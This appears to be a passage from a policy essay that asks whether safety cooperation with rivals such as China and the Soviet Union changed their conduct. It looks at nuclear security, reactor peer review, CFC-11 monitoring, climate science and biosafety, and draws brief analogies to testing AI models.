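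When Stanford University began a new series of workshops with Chinese nuclear experts in 2014, Chinese engineers could already build whatever security systems they considered necessary. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) explains that the two sides therefore concentrated on which threats to prepare for. They worked through imagined attacks with radioactive material, for example. This also avoided most disputes about handing over technology. The same approach may suit AI, since China's leading developers can already build most of the tests they decide they need.

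Nobody outside China knows how much of this reached the weapons complex. Hecker writes at one point that he and his colleagues are not sure how much the weapons sites adopted, because they lost direct contact in 1999. But elsewhere he says he believes that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the weapons academy could learn from the civilian institute. His more cautious statement has better support, since the academy has access to the civilian institute's methods but no outsider has been able to check whether its staff use them.

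Hecker is an unusually well-placed witness because he has visited China some 40 times since 1994, but he is also defending his own work. He led one of the laboratories involved, lobbied for the exchange in Washington and tried for years to revive it. His reports of what he saw and heard deserve more weight than his conclusion that the programme was "the correct course".

Opponents of nuclear cooperation with China describe a much less equal bargain. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that China's nuclear industry grew in considerable part by systematically acquiring foreign technology. It also says that Chinese officials put expansion ahead of safety and that regulators could not keep up. If that is right, American help strengthened a competitor without changing its priorities. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, makes a related complaint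 about the Energy Department's current research partnerships, and Hecker thinks it sounds alarmingly like the Cox Report. This criticism is more convincing about reactor trade and open scientific research than about the laboratory exchange, which was tiny and dealt mainly with security.

Ending the exchange also did less to isolate China's weapons scientists than critics of the exchange might have hoped, because they had been working with Russia's weapons laboratories since about 1992. In 2020 the president of the Chinese academy wrote to two of those laboratories about their continuing cooperation and deep friendship. Hecker found that this work dealt mostly with science relevant to weapons, not with the security of nuclear material. In 1994, he and his colleagues had suspected that Russia might already have helped China with permissive action links.

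Official American cooperation with China on nuclear security has stopped, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Unofficial contact continues. In July 2026 specialists from both countries met at the training centre outside Beijing and discussed security rules for new kinds of reactor and the use of AI to detect intruders at nuclear sites.

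## Whether contact was the cause: reactor safety, ozone and climate

China would probably have learned to keep track of its nuclear material without American training, though later and perhaps less well. Whenever a rival becomes safer after contact, it might have done so anyway, and secrecy makes this hard to check for weapons. Nuclear power stations, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases are easier to study because researchers have measured them for decades. In all three fields, competing countries shared expertise and some of their conduct improved, but other changes at the time may also explain the improvement.

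### How reactor operators watch one another

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, an operator in France or Japan could run its own plants faultlessly and still lose public support, and with it any chance of building more. On 15 May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. WANO traces its creation to the realisation that an event at one plant affected every plant. American operators had reached the same conclusion after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees considers the American institute a surprising success for self-regulation.

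WANO's main tool is peer review. A team of specialists from other operators visits a plant, compares what it sees with WANO's written objectives for areas such as operations, maintenance and training, and reports what the plant does well and what it should improve. The first review took place in 1992 at Paks in Hungary, and WANO later required members to undergo them. Reviews now take place every four years, with a follow-up after two, according to WANO's *Peer review*. Teams also visit company headquarters, where managers set the budgets that plants depend on.

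Members also share reports of things that go wrong. If a pump fails in an unexpected way, the operator reports it, analysts look for the cause, and other plants learn that their own pumps may have the same fault. The report helps only if those plants change a procedure or retrain their staff. Zhou, Luo and Lee (2026), in *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices*, describe training as the step that turns a lesson in a report into something operators do routinely.

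Finally, operators compare their performance. WANO used to rely mostly on periodic visits, but it now also collects about 60 indicators every quarter from more than 400 reactors, including early signs of trouble such as a growing maintenance backlog. WANO chose the indicators partly by using machine learning to search more than 1,000 old review reports for patterns that preceded serious problems, according to its chief executive in World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*.

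Nearly all of this is secret. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the study of nuclear locks, has also examined industry associations in nuclear power and aviation. He told Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds his research, that the operators of a badly run plant will show its figures to competitors but not to newspapers. He thinks "private naming and shaming" works better than the public kind in these industries. The secrecy may well make operators more honest with each other, but it stops outsiders from checking whether the reviews work.

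### Whether the association made reactors safer

The world's reactors became more reliable after 1989. A trip is an automatic shutdown by a reactor's safety systems, and frequent trips suggest poor maintenance or operation. In 2007 reactors averaged 0.6 unplanned trips per 7,000 hours of running, or roughly one a year for every two reactors, a third of the 1990 rate. Between 1990 and 2007 the average radiation dose to a reactor's whole workforce fell by a factor of 2.6. Both figures come from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2019).

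Operators had reasons to reduce trips even without WANO, since a reactor that shuts down earns nothing until it restarts. American operators had been working on the problem for a decade before WANO existed, and their unplanned trips fell from more than 500 in 1985 to about 50 in 2007. The NEA credits much of the fall in radiation doses to stricter use of an older principle, that exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable. Practically every commercial operator also joined WANO, so nobody can compare members with similar companies that stayed out.

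The best evidence for an effect is that the weaker performers caught up. Workers in countries outside the OECD used to receive higher radiation doses than workers in OECD countries, but the gap narrowed. The NEA attributes this partly to peer review and the exchange of experience between operators. Doses also fell sharply between 1995 and 2005 at graphite reactors of the Chernobyl type. Learning from better plants could explain these improvements, but so could the safety upgrades that Western governments were funding at Soviet-designed plants in those years and Russia's recovery from its economic collapse. WANO probably sped up the improvement, but nobody has measured by how much.

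The gains were also slowing by the end of the 1990s. Nuclear Engineering International's *A limit to improvement* (2000) found that unplanned reactor trips, radiation doses and some other indicators had begun to level off after years of steady progress.

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, belonged to WANO. Zhou and colleagues report that the Japanese industry afterwards blamed a habit of meeting the legal minimum instead of learning from experience abroad. Membership had given the company access to that experience but had not made the company act on it. The indicators would not have revealed the danger either, since a plant whose sea wall is too low can still run for years without a trip. After the accident, WANO extended its reviews to emergency preparedness and some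 aspects of design.

### China's regulator and its reactors

China had no nuclear power stations when it began learning to regulate them. In 1981 the United States started helping it build a safety regulator "nearly from scratch", according to Yanliang Pan's 2026 history of the cooperation in the Foreign Service Journal. By the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the national laboratories. Many took senior posts when they returned and introduced American practices. Hecker likewise remembers China as a latecomer eager to learn.

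China also gained safety features by buying foreign reactors. *China's Response to Nuclear Safety Pre- and Post-Fukushima*, by Lam, Cheung and colleagues, lists designs from France, Canada, Russia and the United States. The most important American design was Westinghouse's AP1000. In 2006 the US government allowed Westinghouse to sell China the reactor and the technology behind it. Older reactors need pumps and electricity to cool the core in an emergency. The AP1000 instead uses gravity to bring down water stored above the reactor, and natural circulation to carry heat away. It can cool itself for about three days without power or any action by staff, so it would have been much better protected against the loss of power that led to the meltdowns at Fukushima.

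#### The record today

China's safety record is good by the available measures. Lam and colleagues found no event above level 1 on the international 0-to-7 scale up to about 2018. In 2023, 33 of 54 Chinese units scored the maximum of 100 on WANO's performance index, according to WNTI's *China Country Review* (2025). China's nuclear industry association says that more than 40 units did so in 2025 (Seetao's *China's nuclear power safety operation continues to maintain international advanced level* (2026)). These scores rest on data that operators supply, and the industry has an interest in publicising them. They are also weak evidence of how a plant would cope with a rare disaster, as was the case at Fukushima.

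Outside reviewers are positive but more cautious. In July 2025 a team from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, found that China had made significant progress in regulating nuclear safety, but warned that the regulator's staff must grow with the industry. China had 32 reactors at the agency's previous review in 2016 and 59 in 2025 (ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025)). Lam and colleagues are more critical of the system around the reactors, citing overlapping authorities, too few safety professionals, little transparency and a lack of independent checks on safety assessments.

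#### How much China did for itself

Timing, rather than foreign advice or Chinese rules, explains part of China's reactor safety record. China built most of its reactors after 1990, when better designs were available to buy, while most reactors in other countries are older. Any country that started as late and could afford modern reactors would have had this advantage.

Domestic rules explain a good deal more. Within days of the Fukushima accident, China's cabinet stopped approving new plants and ordered safety checks on every reactor in operation or under construction. The nine-month review found that some sites had no adequate plan for an emergency at several reactors at once, and that the Qinshan plant might not withstand an extreme storm surge. No foreign organisation could have ordered a pause in the world's largest reactor-building programme. The accident alone might have made the government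 act, even if no Chinese engineer had ever visited an American laboratory.

China's regulator also sets strict limits on calculated risk. Engineers use the chances of different failures to estimate how often each reactor design would suffer core damage. The limit is one such accident in 10,000 years of operation for existing reactors and one in 100,000 for new ones. If all 59 reactors only just met the older limit, China could expect core damage about once in 170 years, compared with about once in 1,700 years under the newer limit. Lam and colleagues give the American limit for new reactors as one in 10,000 years, which makes the Chinese limit ten times stricter. These estimates come from models, which can leave out the failure that causes an actual accident.

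Much of the foreign help reached Chinese plants through domestic rules, so the two explanations partly overlap. Zhou and colleagues call China's approach "state-embedded". The regulator writes internationally recommended practices into licences and inspections, and a national database collects incident reports from every plant. In Japan, by contrast, an industry body adapts WANO's expectations and spreads them through peer pressure. Ding noticed a similar pattern in aviation. American airlines encourage staff to report mistakes by protecting them from punishment. The Chinese authorities adopted the goal of full reporting, but they responded to staff's fear of reporting by increasing the punishment for staying silent.

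There is a strong case that contact helped shape the Chinese regulator. The trainees' careers link American practice to Chinese offices, and help began before China had a fleet of reactors to regulate. France or the IAEA could have trained Chinese regulators instead, but that would also have been contact. Only the Chinese government, however, could give the regulator its authority over plants.

In 2018 Washington heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China, citing theft of technology and possible military uses. China's safety record did not visibly worsen, but this is only a partial test of what happens when contact stops, because safety contact continued. Staff from the American regulator attended a workshop in Beijing in November 2019, according to IRDP, the regulator's programme for foreign partners, and the 2025 IAEA team included American expertise (Nuclear Engineering International's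 *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*). By 2018 China also had a working regulator and thousands of trained staff. The outcome suggests that China no longer depended on buying American reactors, but it is weak evidence on whether China had needed American help in the 1980s.

#### A competitor

The same contacts helped China become a rival supplier. Chinese engineers developed the AP1000 into a larger reactor, the CAP1400, and connected the first one to the grid in October 2024 (World Nuclear Association's *Global Nuclear Industry Performance*). China's main export model, the Hualong One, derives largely from the French reactors China bought for Daya Bay, near Hong Kong. Pakistan already runs two Hualong Ones. CSIS's *China’s Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan* describes continued interest in exports as part of Beijing's plans to 2030.

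Most of this capability came through commercial sales that explicitly included technology, not through advice on inspections. Pan adds that Chinese hackers broke into Westinghouse's systems while the legal transfer was under negotiation. But commercial and safety contact were hard to separate. American diplomats rewarded Chinese promises on nuclear exports with access to reactors, and a country with a trusted regulator finds it easier to sell reactors abroad. Westinghouse also gained, since it had failed to sell the AP1000 elsewhere, and American engineers used lessons from the Chinese projects when they built two AP1000s in Georgia.

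### The return of a banned chemical

Scientists can measure how much of a banned ozone-depleting chemical reaches the air, whatever governments say about it. Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet light, and it is also a powerful greenhouse gas. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase it out, with a final deadline of 2010 for developing countries.

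Shared science played a large part in that agreement, but it was not the only influence. American chemists had identified the danger in 1974, and international panels of scientists then kept governments informed. China joined the protocol in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to help poorer ones pay for the change. In 1999 the protocol's fund promised China $150 million to close its CFC factories. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. Because China received evidence, money and a threat to its trade at nearly the same time, we cannot tell from its decision to join which mattered most.

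A later violation makes it easier to separate them. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that CFC-11 was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, after 2012. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily account for such a rise, so somebody appeared to be making the gas again.

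Montzka's instruments, spread around the world, pointed to eastern Asia but could not identify the country. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two stations much closer to the source, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. The stations recorded bursts of the gas when the wind came from particular directions, and the team used wind models to trace the bursts to their source. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12.

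Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, mostly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China*. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from other countries, but large areas of the world have no monitoring station close enough to detect the emissions.

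Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also visited factories in 2018. They found 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

The Chinese government then cracked down on illegal production, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, put eastern China's emissions at 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–17 level and slightly below their level before the rise began.

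China's government had accepted the science on ozone decades before 2018, and the foam makers were knowingly breaking the law because it saved them money. What changed in 2018 was that foreigners could show that the law was not working. Further dialogue about the dangers of CFCs would probably have achieved nothing, since the officials taking part already agreed and the people making the gas were not involved.

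The timing suggests, however, that exposure was not the only cause. CFC-11 escapes from foam slowly, so emissions lag behind production. Park and colleagues also measured two chemicals linked to its manufacture, and found that these had declined one to two years before CFC-11 did. They infer that production fell during 2017 and 2018, so the fall may have started before Montzka's paper appeared. Beijing was already sending inspectors to the provinces as part of a wider campaign against pollution, and they may have frightened some producers into stopping. In Meteorological Technology International's *NASA-funded network tracks the rise and fall of ozone pollutants*, Qing Liang, a NASA scientist who worked with Park on the study of eastern China, credits action "in China, and perhaps elsewhere". Most likely, foreign monitoring turned a local enforcement problem into an international embarrassment,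 and made sure that the government completed a crackdown it may already have begun.

Monitoring also depended on shared science. Scientists from several countries had spent decades agreeing on how to measure these gases, which made their findings hard to dismiss. But once the instruments existed, they worked whether or not China cooperated. The closest equivalent in AI is testing an open-weight model, as British and American officials did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Foreign testers can find out what such a model will do without asking its developer, but they would have to ask which tests the developer ran before releasing it.

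### How the climate panel involves national scientists

Preventing climate change would cost far more than preventing ozone loss, and governments developed a more elaborate process for agreeing on the science. In 1988 two UN bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Every few years the panel asks hundreds of scientists to assess published research on the climate, the effects of warming and ways to limit it, but it does no research itself.

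Governments nominate the authors, and each working group has leaders from both richer and poorer countries. Scientists write the long chapters, but government delegates must approve the short summary line by line. The panel is therefore an epistemic community that includes government officials, and it can influence a country in two ways. The country's scientists spend years working closely with foreign colleagues, and its officials endorse the conclusions, which makes it awkward to deny them later.

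Chinese scientists have helped lead the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Qin Dahe, a former head of China's national weather service, co-chaired the working group on climate science for the 2007 and 2013 reports, and Zhai Panmao co-chaired it for the 2021 report. China published its own national climate assessment in 2006 and its first national climate programme in 2007. Its government has not routinely disputed that people are warming the planet. The panel probably deserves some credit for this, because Chinese leaders heard its conclusions from scientists they had appointed themselves.

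China accepted the science but still refused a binding limit on emissions at the Copenhagen summit in 2009, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the problem. The panel's line-by-line approval also lets governments protect their interests. In 2014 delegates cut a summary's charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income, because the groupings could have affected later negotiations over who should pay. The panel is therefore good evidence that contact can spread a shared account of a danger, but not that it changes conduct when the change is expensive.

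### Europe's carbon market in China

An emissions trading system puts a price on pollution. The government issues allowances, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide, and companies must hand in enough to cover their emissions. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare allowances to those that can't. The United States used this method against acid rain in the 1990s, and the European Union opened the first large carbon market in 2005.

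Europeans then helped China to build a carbon market. From 2014 to 2017 the EU ran a project worth about €5 million that trained Chinese officials and companies, and in 2017 it promised another €10 million. But China had announced seven regional trial markets in 2011 and opened the first, in Shenzhen, in 2013, so the project cannot have caused the decision to create them. The European example could have, and so could money. Under a UN scheme, European companies had paid for emission cuts at Chinese factories and counted them towards their own obligations. Chinese companies had learned to measure and sell emission cuts, and a domestic market let them keep using those skills when Europe stopped accepting credits from new Chinese projects after 2012.

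European influence is easier to see in how the national market, which began trading in July 2021, operates. Companies must report their emissions every year, outside firms check the reports, and an electronic registry records who holds each allowance. These procedures resemble those of the European system, and the training covered this kind of detail.

China left out the central feature of the European system, a fixed legal limit on companies' total emissions. Instead, the number of allowances each Chinese company receives depends on how much it produces. If the government allows 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a power station that produces a million megawatt-hours and emits 900,000 tonnes receives 800,000 allowances and has to buy 100,000. If it raises its output by a fifth at the same efficiency, it receives 960,000 and has to buy 120,000. The system penalises dirty production but lets total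 emissions grow with the economy. This suited a government that controlled many electricity prices and did not want to restrain growth.

The trial markets offer an unusually good test because similar companies outside the seven regions did not have to take part. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared the two groups in *The Effectiveness of China's Regional Carbon Market Pilots in Reducing Firm Emissions* and found that the trials reduced companies' emissions by 16.7 percent and emissions per unit of output by 9.7 percent. Another comparison, *When Carbon Emission Trading Meets a Regulated Industry* (Cao, Ho and colleagues, 2021), had less encouraging results. The power stations it covered burned less coal because they generated less electricity, and did not become more efficient. Stations outside the trial regions may have generated some of that electricity instead, in which case national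 emissions fell by less than the regional figures suggest.

Most of the trials were already running when the European project began, so the project should not get credit for these reductions, although some of the trials had received European advice earlier. The project did more for the national market. The market's effect is harder to measure because it applied to all large power companies at once, leaving no similar group for comparison.

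China also had strong reasons of its own to burn less coal. In January 2013 severe smog in Beijing caused public anger across the country, and that September the government ordered cuts in coal use around its largest cities. National coal consumption then stopped growing for several years. Foreign influence played some part in this too, since the American embassy had been publishing hourly readings of Beijing's air since 2008, and they were often worse than the official account. China also had industrial reasons to move away from fossil fuels. Making solar panels, batteries and electric cars would bring exports and jobs, and electric cars would reduce its dependence on imported oil. These policies would have made sense for China even without any knowledge of emissions trading, and they have probably done far more than the carbon market to limit its emissions.

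European advisers were therefore helping a government that already wanted cleaner industry, and they mostly changed its methods. In August 2025 China announced that it would introduce fixed emissions limits in its carbon market from 2027, which would bring the market closer to the European design. It will start with industries whose emissions have already stopped growing, where a limit will cost least.

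## Rules on paper and work in the laboratory: biosafety

Foreign monitoring stations caught China's foam makers using CFC-11 because the gas drifts across borders. A well-run laboratory releases nothing that outsiders could detect, so they rarely know whether its staff follow the rules. Biology is therefore a hard test of the premise of conduct, that a rival keeps to a safety practice even when this puts it at a disadvantage. The Soviet Union adopted safety rules close to Western ones while it secretly engineered germs for war. China accepted French help with its most secure laboratory but did its coronavirus research in other laboratories with lighter precautions.

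### Preventing accidents and preventing misuse

Biosafety means preventing accidental infections and leaks, while biosecurity means preventing people from stealing germs or using them to do harm. Laboratory staff can excel at biosafety and have no interest in biosecurity, since even people who grow anthrax for bombs need to avoid catching it. American biosafety specialists first met in 1955 at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the country's biological weapons programme. Everyone at the meeting was from the military and the sessions were classified, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

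Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy people ill, and requires little more than good hygiene. Level 2 covers germs such as salmonella. Staff restrict entry and use a ventilated cabinet for work likely to create a spray. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious disease through the air, such as tuberculosis. Fans draw air into the laboratory, and filters clean it on the way out. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, which are often fatal and hard to treat. Staff typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply and take a chemical shower before they leave.

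Laboratory safety depends partly on equipment, such as filters, that an inspector can check in an afternoon, but also on what tired people do at the end of a long experiment. Each higher biosafety level costs more and slows the work, so the choice of level for an experiment is a good test of whether a laboratory will follow a safety norm despite the expense and delay.

### Soviet scientists at Asilomar

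In the early 1970s, American biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might create new diseases. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments until they could meet.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. The participants agreed that most of the research could go ahead if each experiment had containment suited to its risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then made containment rules a condition of its funding.

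Alexander Bayev led the Soviet delegation at Asilomar, according to a photograph caption at the National Library of Medicine. Science History Institute's *Color transparency of Vladimir Engelgardt* (1975) shows that the biochemist Vladimir Engelhardt was there too. The historian Matthew Cobb writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that members of the delegation were involved in the secret Soviet weapons programme. A summary of another article by Cobb, South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), says that three Soviet scientists attended and that they "played dumb" about their country's abilities. Both accounts rest on Cobb's research, and neither explains what each man did for the programme.

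The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how David Baltimore opened the conference by calling recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, then said the meeting was "not designed to deal with that question". One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against engineering microbes for military use. Berg replaced this with a vaguer sentence about experiments nobody should attempt with the containment then available. Soviet delegates could therefore accept everything the conference decided without contradicting what their government was doing at home.

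The Asilomar conference also spread laboratory techniques. The programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), lists Berg's review of current methods of joining DNA right after Baltimore's introduction. Alex Capron, who attended, told Connecticut Public (2025) that scientists queued at a payphone during breaks to tell colleagues back home about the advances they had just heard about. He remembers them as mostly "worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work".

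Some of what the participants learned was both a laboratory technique and a safety measure. Berg and colleagues report that participants used their free time to design bacteria and carrier DNA that would be safer for such experiments. A bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory protects the public and lets scientists do experiments that would otherwise be too dangerous.

### Two sets of Soviet laboratories

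The Soviet government issued temporary written rules for recombinant DNA work in civil science in 1978 and fuller ones in 1989, which drew partly on the NIH guidelines, according to Novossiolova (2015), in *Dual-Use Science and Bioethics*. On paper, the Soviet rules were tougher than the American ones. The 1989 rules applied to every organisation, including factories, while the NIH guidelines covered only federally funded research. Under the 1978 rules, inspectors already had the legal power to stop work.

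The use of American guidelines is good evidence of foreign influence on the content of the rules, though Soviet officials could have read the guidelines without meeting an American. Russia also had its own, older tradition of laboratory safety, which Novossiolova traces to the nineteenth-century fight against plague. Doctors had designs for respirators by 1878 and were using crude versions by 1910.

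It is much harder to find out how well civilian laboratories followed the rules. An international survey in 1980 counted only six Soviet laboratories doing genetic engineering, all at fairly low containment. With so little risky work under way, following the rules cannot have been much of a burden.

The survey did not count the weapons laboratories. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a new programme around genetic engineering to between 1969 and 1971. In April 1974 the government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did much of the work. One of its aims was to make plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics.

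The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in April 1972, when it was already violating the treaty's terms. The Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), and had no system of inspections. The Soviet biological weapons programme kept growing and continued in Russia into the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

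#### Why the rules did not restrain the weapons scientists

Soviet biologists had strong reasons to want the programme. For decades the government had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme with Zilinskas, thinks biologists promoted it as a quick way to rebuild their field (Nuclear Secrecy Blog). Their most influential advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Soviet leadership. He reportedly said that the Communist Party would give nothing for ten new medicines but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the remark is authentic, but it fits the accounts of scientists he interviewed. These laboratories would have lost much of their funding by following the Convention.

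Soviet leaders also distrusted American restraint. President Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969. In August 1972 the United States let the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, and three colleagues visit former weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre. This engagement was unusually generous, but Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial, and the conversion had barely begun. Soviet weapons scientists later told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that the KGB had told them the American programme was continuing. According to *Science without conscience is the death of the soul* in The New York Review of Books, officials told the scientists that the Convention was merely a screen for that programme.

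Secrecy kept colleagues from objecting. Novossiolova describes a 1947 decree that made unpublished research a state secret and punished disclosure with eight to twenty years in a labour camp. By the 1970s, access to the weapons programme required a special clearance that very few officials held. A civilian biologist who had sincerely accepted the Asilomar norms would probably not have known that anyone was breaking them.

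In 1979 secrecy overrode safety after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Warning local doctors is among the most basic duties after a leak, but the army did not tell the health authorities what they were dealing with. They might have saved more lives if they had known (Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*). Officials seized medical records and blamed contaminated meat, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. Soviet health officials repeated the story in 1988 to American scientists, some of whom found it plausible, and the truth did not come out until 1992.

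#### Caution, technique or both

Soviet leaders had decided to engineer germs at least three years before Asilomar, so the meeting did not give them the idea. It may still have helped their scientists, who heard new results before publication and met the people behind them. Soviet biologists kept up such contacts. The geneticist Alikhanian planned a symposium on genetic engineering for a 1978 congress in Moscow, and his invitation list included Berg and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique. He had good scientific reasons to want them there. Nothing suggests that the symposium served the weapons programme, though anyone in the audience could use what the speakers taught.

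Scientific contact therefore probably spread both caution, which was written into rules for civilian laboratories, and techniques that weapons laboratories could use. Nobody has measured how much the weapons laboratories learned from meetings, and most of it was probably available in journals. An AI developer could similarly test the models it sells for dangerous abilities but exempt a secret military model.

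Contact also revealed little about the programme. In October 1989 the two countries' academies of sciences held a workshop in Soviet Georgia on how genes work, under a formal cooperation agreement (National Academy of Sciences). That year Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected and told British and American intelligence far more than they had learned from years of conferences.

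The motives of Soviet leaders are still uncertain. The official documents remain classified, and Zilinskas relies mainly on former Biopreparat scientists who were not senior enough to know why the leaders made their decisions. The violation itself is not in doubt, because President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

### Jobs for former weapons scientists

After the Soviet collapse, Western governments worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow to pay these scientists for civilian research. Nuclear weapons were the first priority. By 2000 the United States had spent almost $500 million on protecting nuclear material in the region, while dangerous germs had received little attention until recently (*Pathogen proliferation threats from the former Soviet bioweapons complex*).

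Some of the help was practical. In *Retraining in Moscow*, Nagel describes teaching scientific English to former weapons scientists for an American foundation that also paid for laboratory repairs. More than half of those at one two-week workshop came from Obolensk, a closed town where scientists had engineered anthrax to resist vaccines. One participant's business card gave his title as "Head of Anthrax Laboratory".

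Evaluations of these programmes gave mixed results. For a 2005 study, Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists with skills useful for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, but those who had received Western grants were less willing. The grants may have reduced their willingness, although scientists who win grants also tend to have better prospects at home. The survey also measured what scientists said they would do, which may differ from what they did.

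In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined a similar programme run by the Energy Department. More than half of the scientists in the projects it reviewed had claimed no experience with weapons, but the department had counted them among its successes.

These payments changed conduct more directly than Asilomar had, because they gave former Biopreparat laboratories another source of income. But the payments reached only laboratories willing to take part. Russia's military biological institutes never opened to outsiders, and Zilinskas thinks they could support a new weapons programme. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, by which time it could pay its own scientists.

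### The French laboratory in Wuhan

China sent nobody to the Asilomar conference and learned its most important lesson in laboratory safety from an accident. In the spring of 2004, a year after the SARS epidemic, the virus escaped from a government institute in Beijing. Nine people fell ill and one died. That November, China issued national regulations for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

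In the same year, China and France agreed to work together on new infectious diseases and to build mainland China's first level 4 laboratory, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. France supplied the design, based on a laboratory in Lyon, along with specialised equipment and training for Chinese staff. French security officials objected that China might use the laboratory for weapons research. Construction finished in 2015, and research on dangerous viruses began there around the start of 2018.

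The two governments had also planned for about fifty French researchers to work in Wuhan over five years, but Radio France reported in 2020 that they never came. It also found that the joint committee supervising the partnership had not met since 2016. France had therefore delivered what it could put in a contract, but not the long period of shared work through which visitors might have passed on tacit knowledge and seen how the laboratory ran.

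American diplomats visited the laboratory around the time it opened and reported in a January 2018 cable that it had a "serious shortage" of the trained technicians and investigators needed to run it safely. Chinese scientists at the laboratory had told them about the problem, which suggests that contact can at least bring out honest information. Some shortage is normal in a new laboratory, and the University of Texas was already helping to train staff. The cable is good evidence that the modern building was ready before enough people were trained to use it, but it does not show that anyone broke a rule.

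The cable also concerned the level 4 laboratory, which was not where the institute did its coronavirus research. Shi Zhengli, who led that research, told the journal Science in 2020 that her group worked with coronaviruses at levels 2 and 3. The viruses came from bats. Some were close relatives of the virus that causes SARS, and none was known to have made people ill. Shi said her laboratory followed Chinese regulations.

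Ralph Baric, an American virologist who had published a paper with Shi in 2015, studied similar viruses at level 3. He later warned that a laboratory working with hundreds of bat viruses at level 2 might eventually run out of luck. Although the two groups had collaborated, they disagreed about which precautions the work needed. Level 3 would have made Shi's experiments slower and more expensive, and neither Chinese law nor the French partnership required it for all of them.

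Scientists and intelligence agencies disagree about whether COVID-19 more likely spread naturally from animals or came from a laboratory accident. The partnership's record would be the same in either case, because the French researchers had failed to arrive and Shi's group had chosen its safety levels before the disease was known.

Gaps between rules and practice also occur outside China, even in countries that teach good practice to others. In 2014 staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose safety advice laboratories around the world follow, sent anthrax that they wrongly believed was dead to colleagues who lacked proper protection. Dozens of people may have been exposed.

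### The Tianjin guidelines

In July 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and a worldwide network of science academies published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which scientists from about twenty countries helped write. Under the ten principles, scientists should consider how others might misuse their work, weigh risks and benefits before starting a project, and train students to do the same. Institutions should give staff a way to report concerns. The guidelines cover misuse, which the organisers of Asilomar had avoided.

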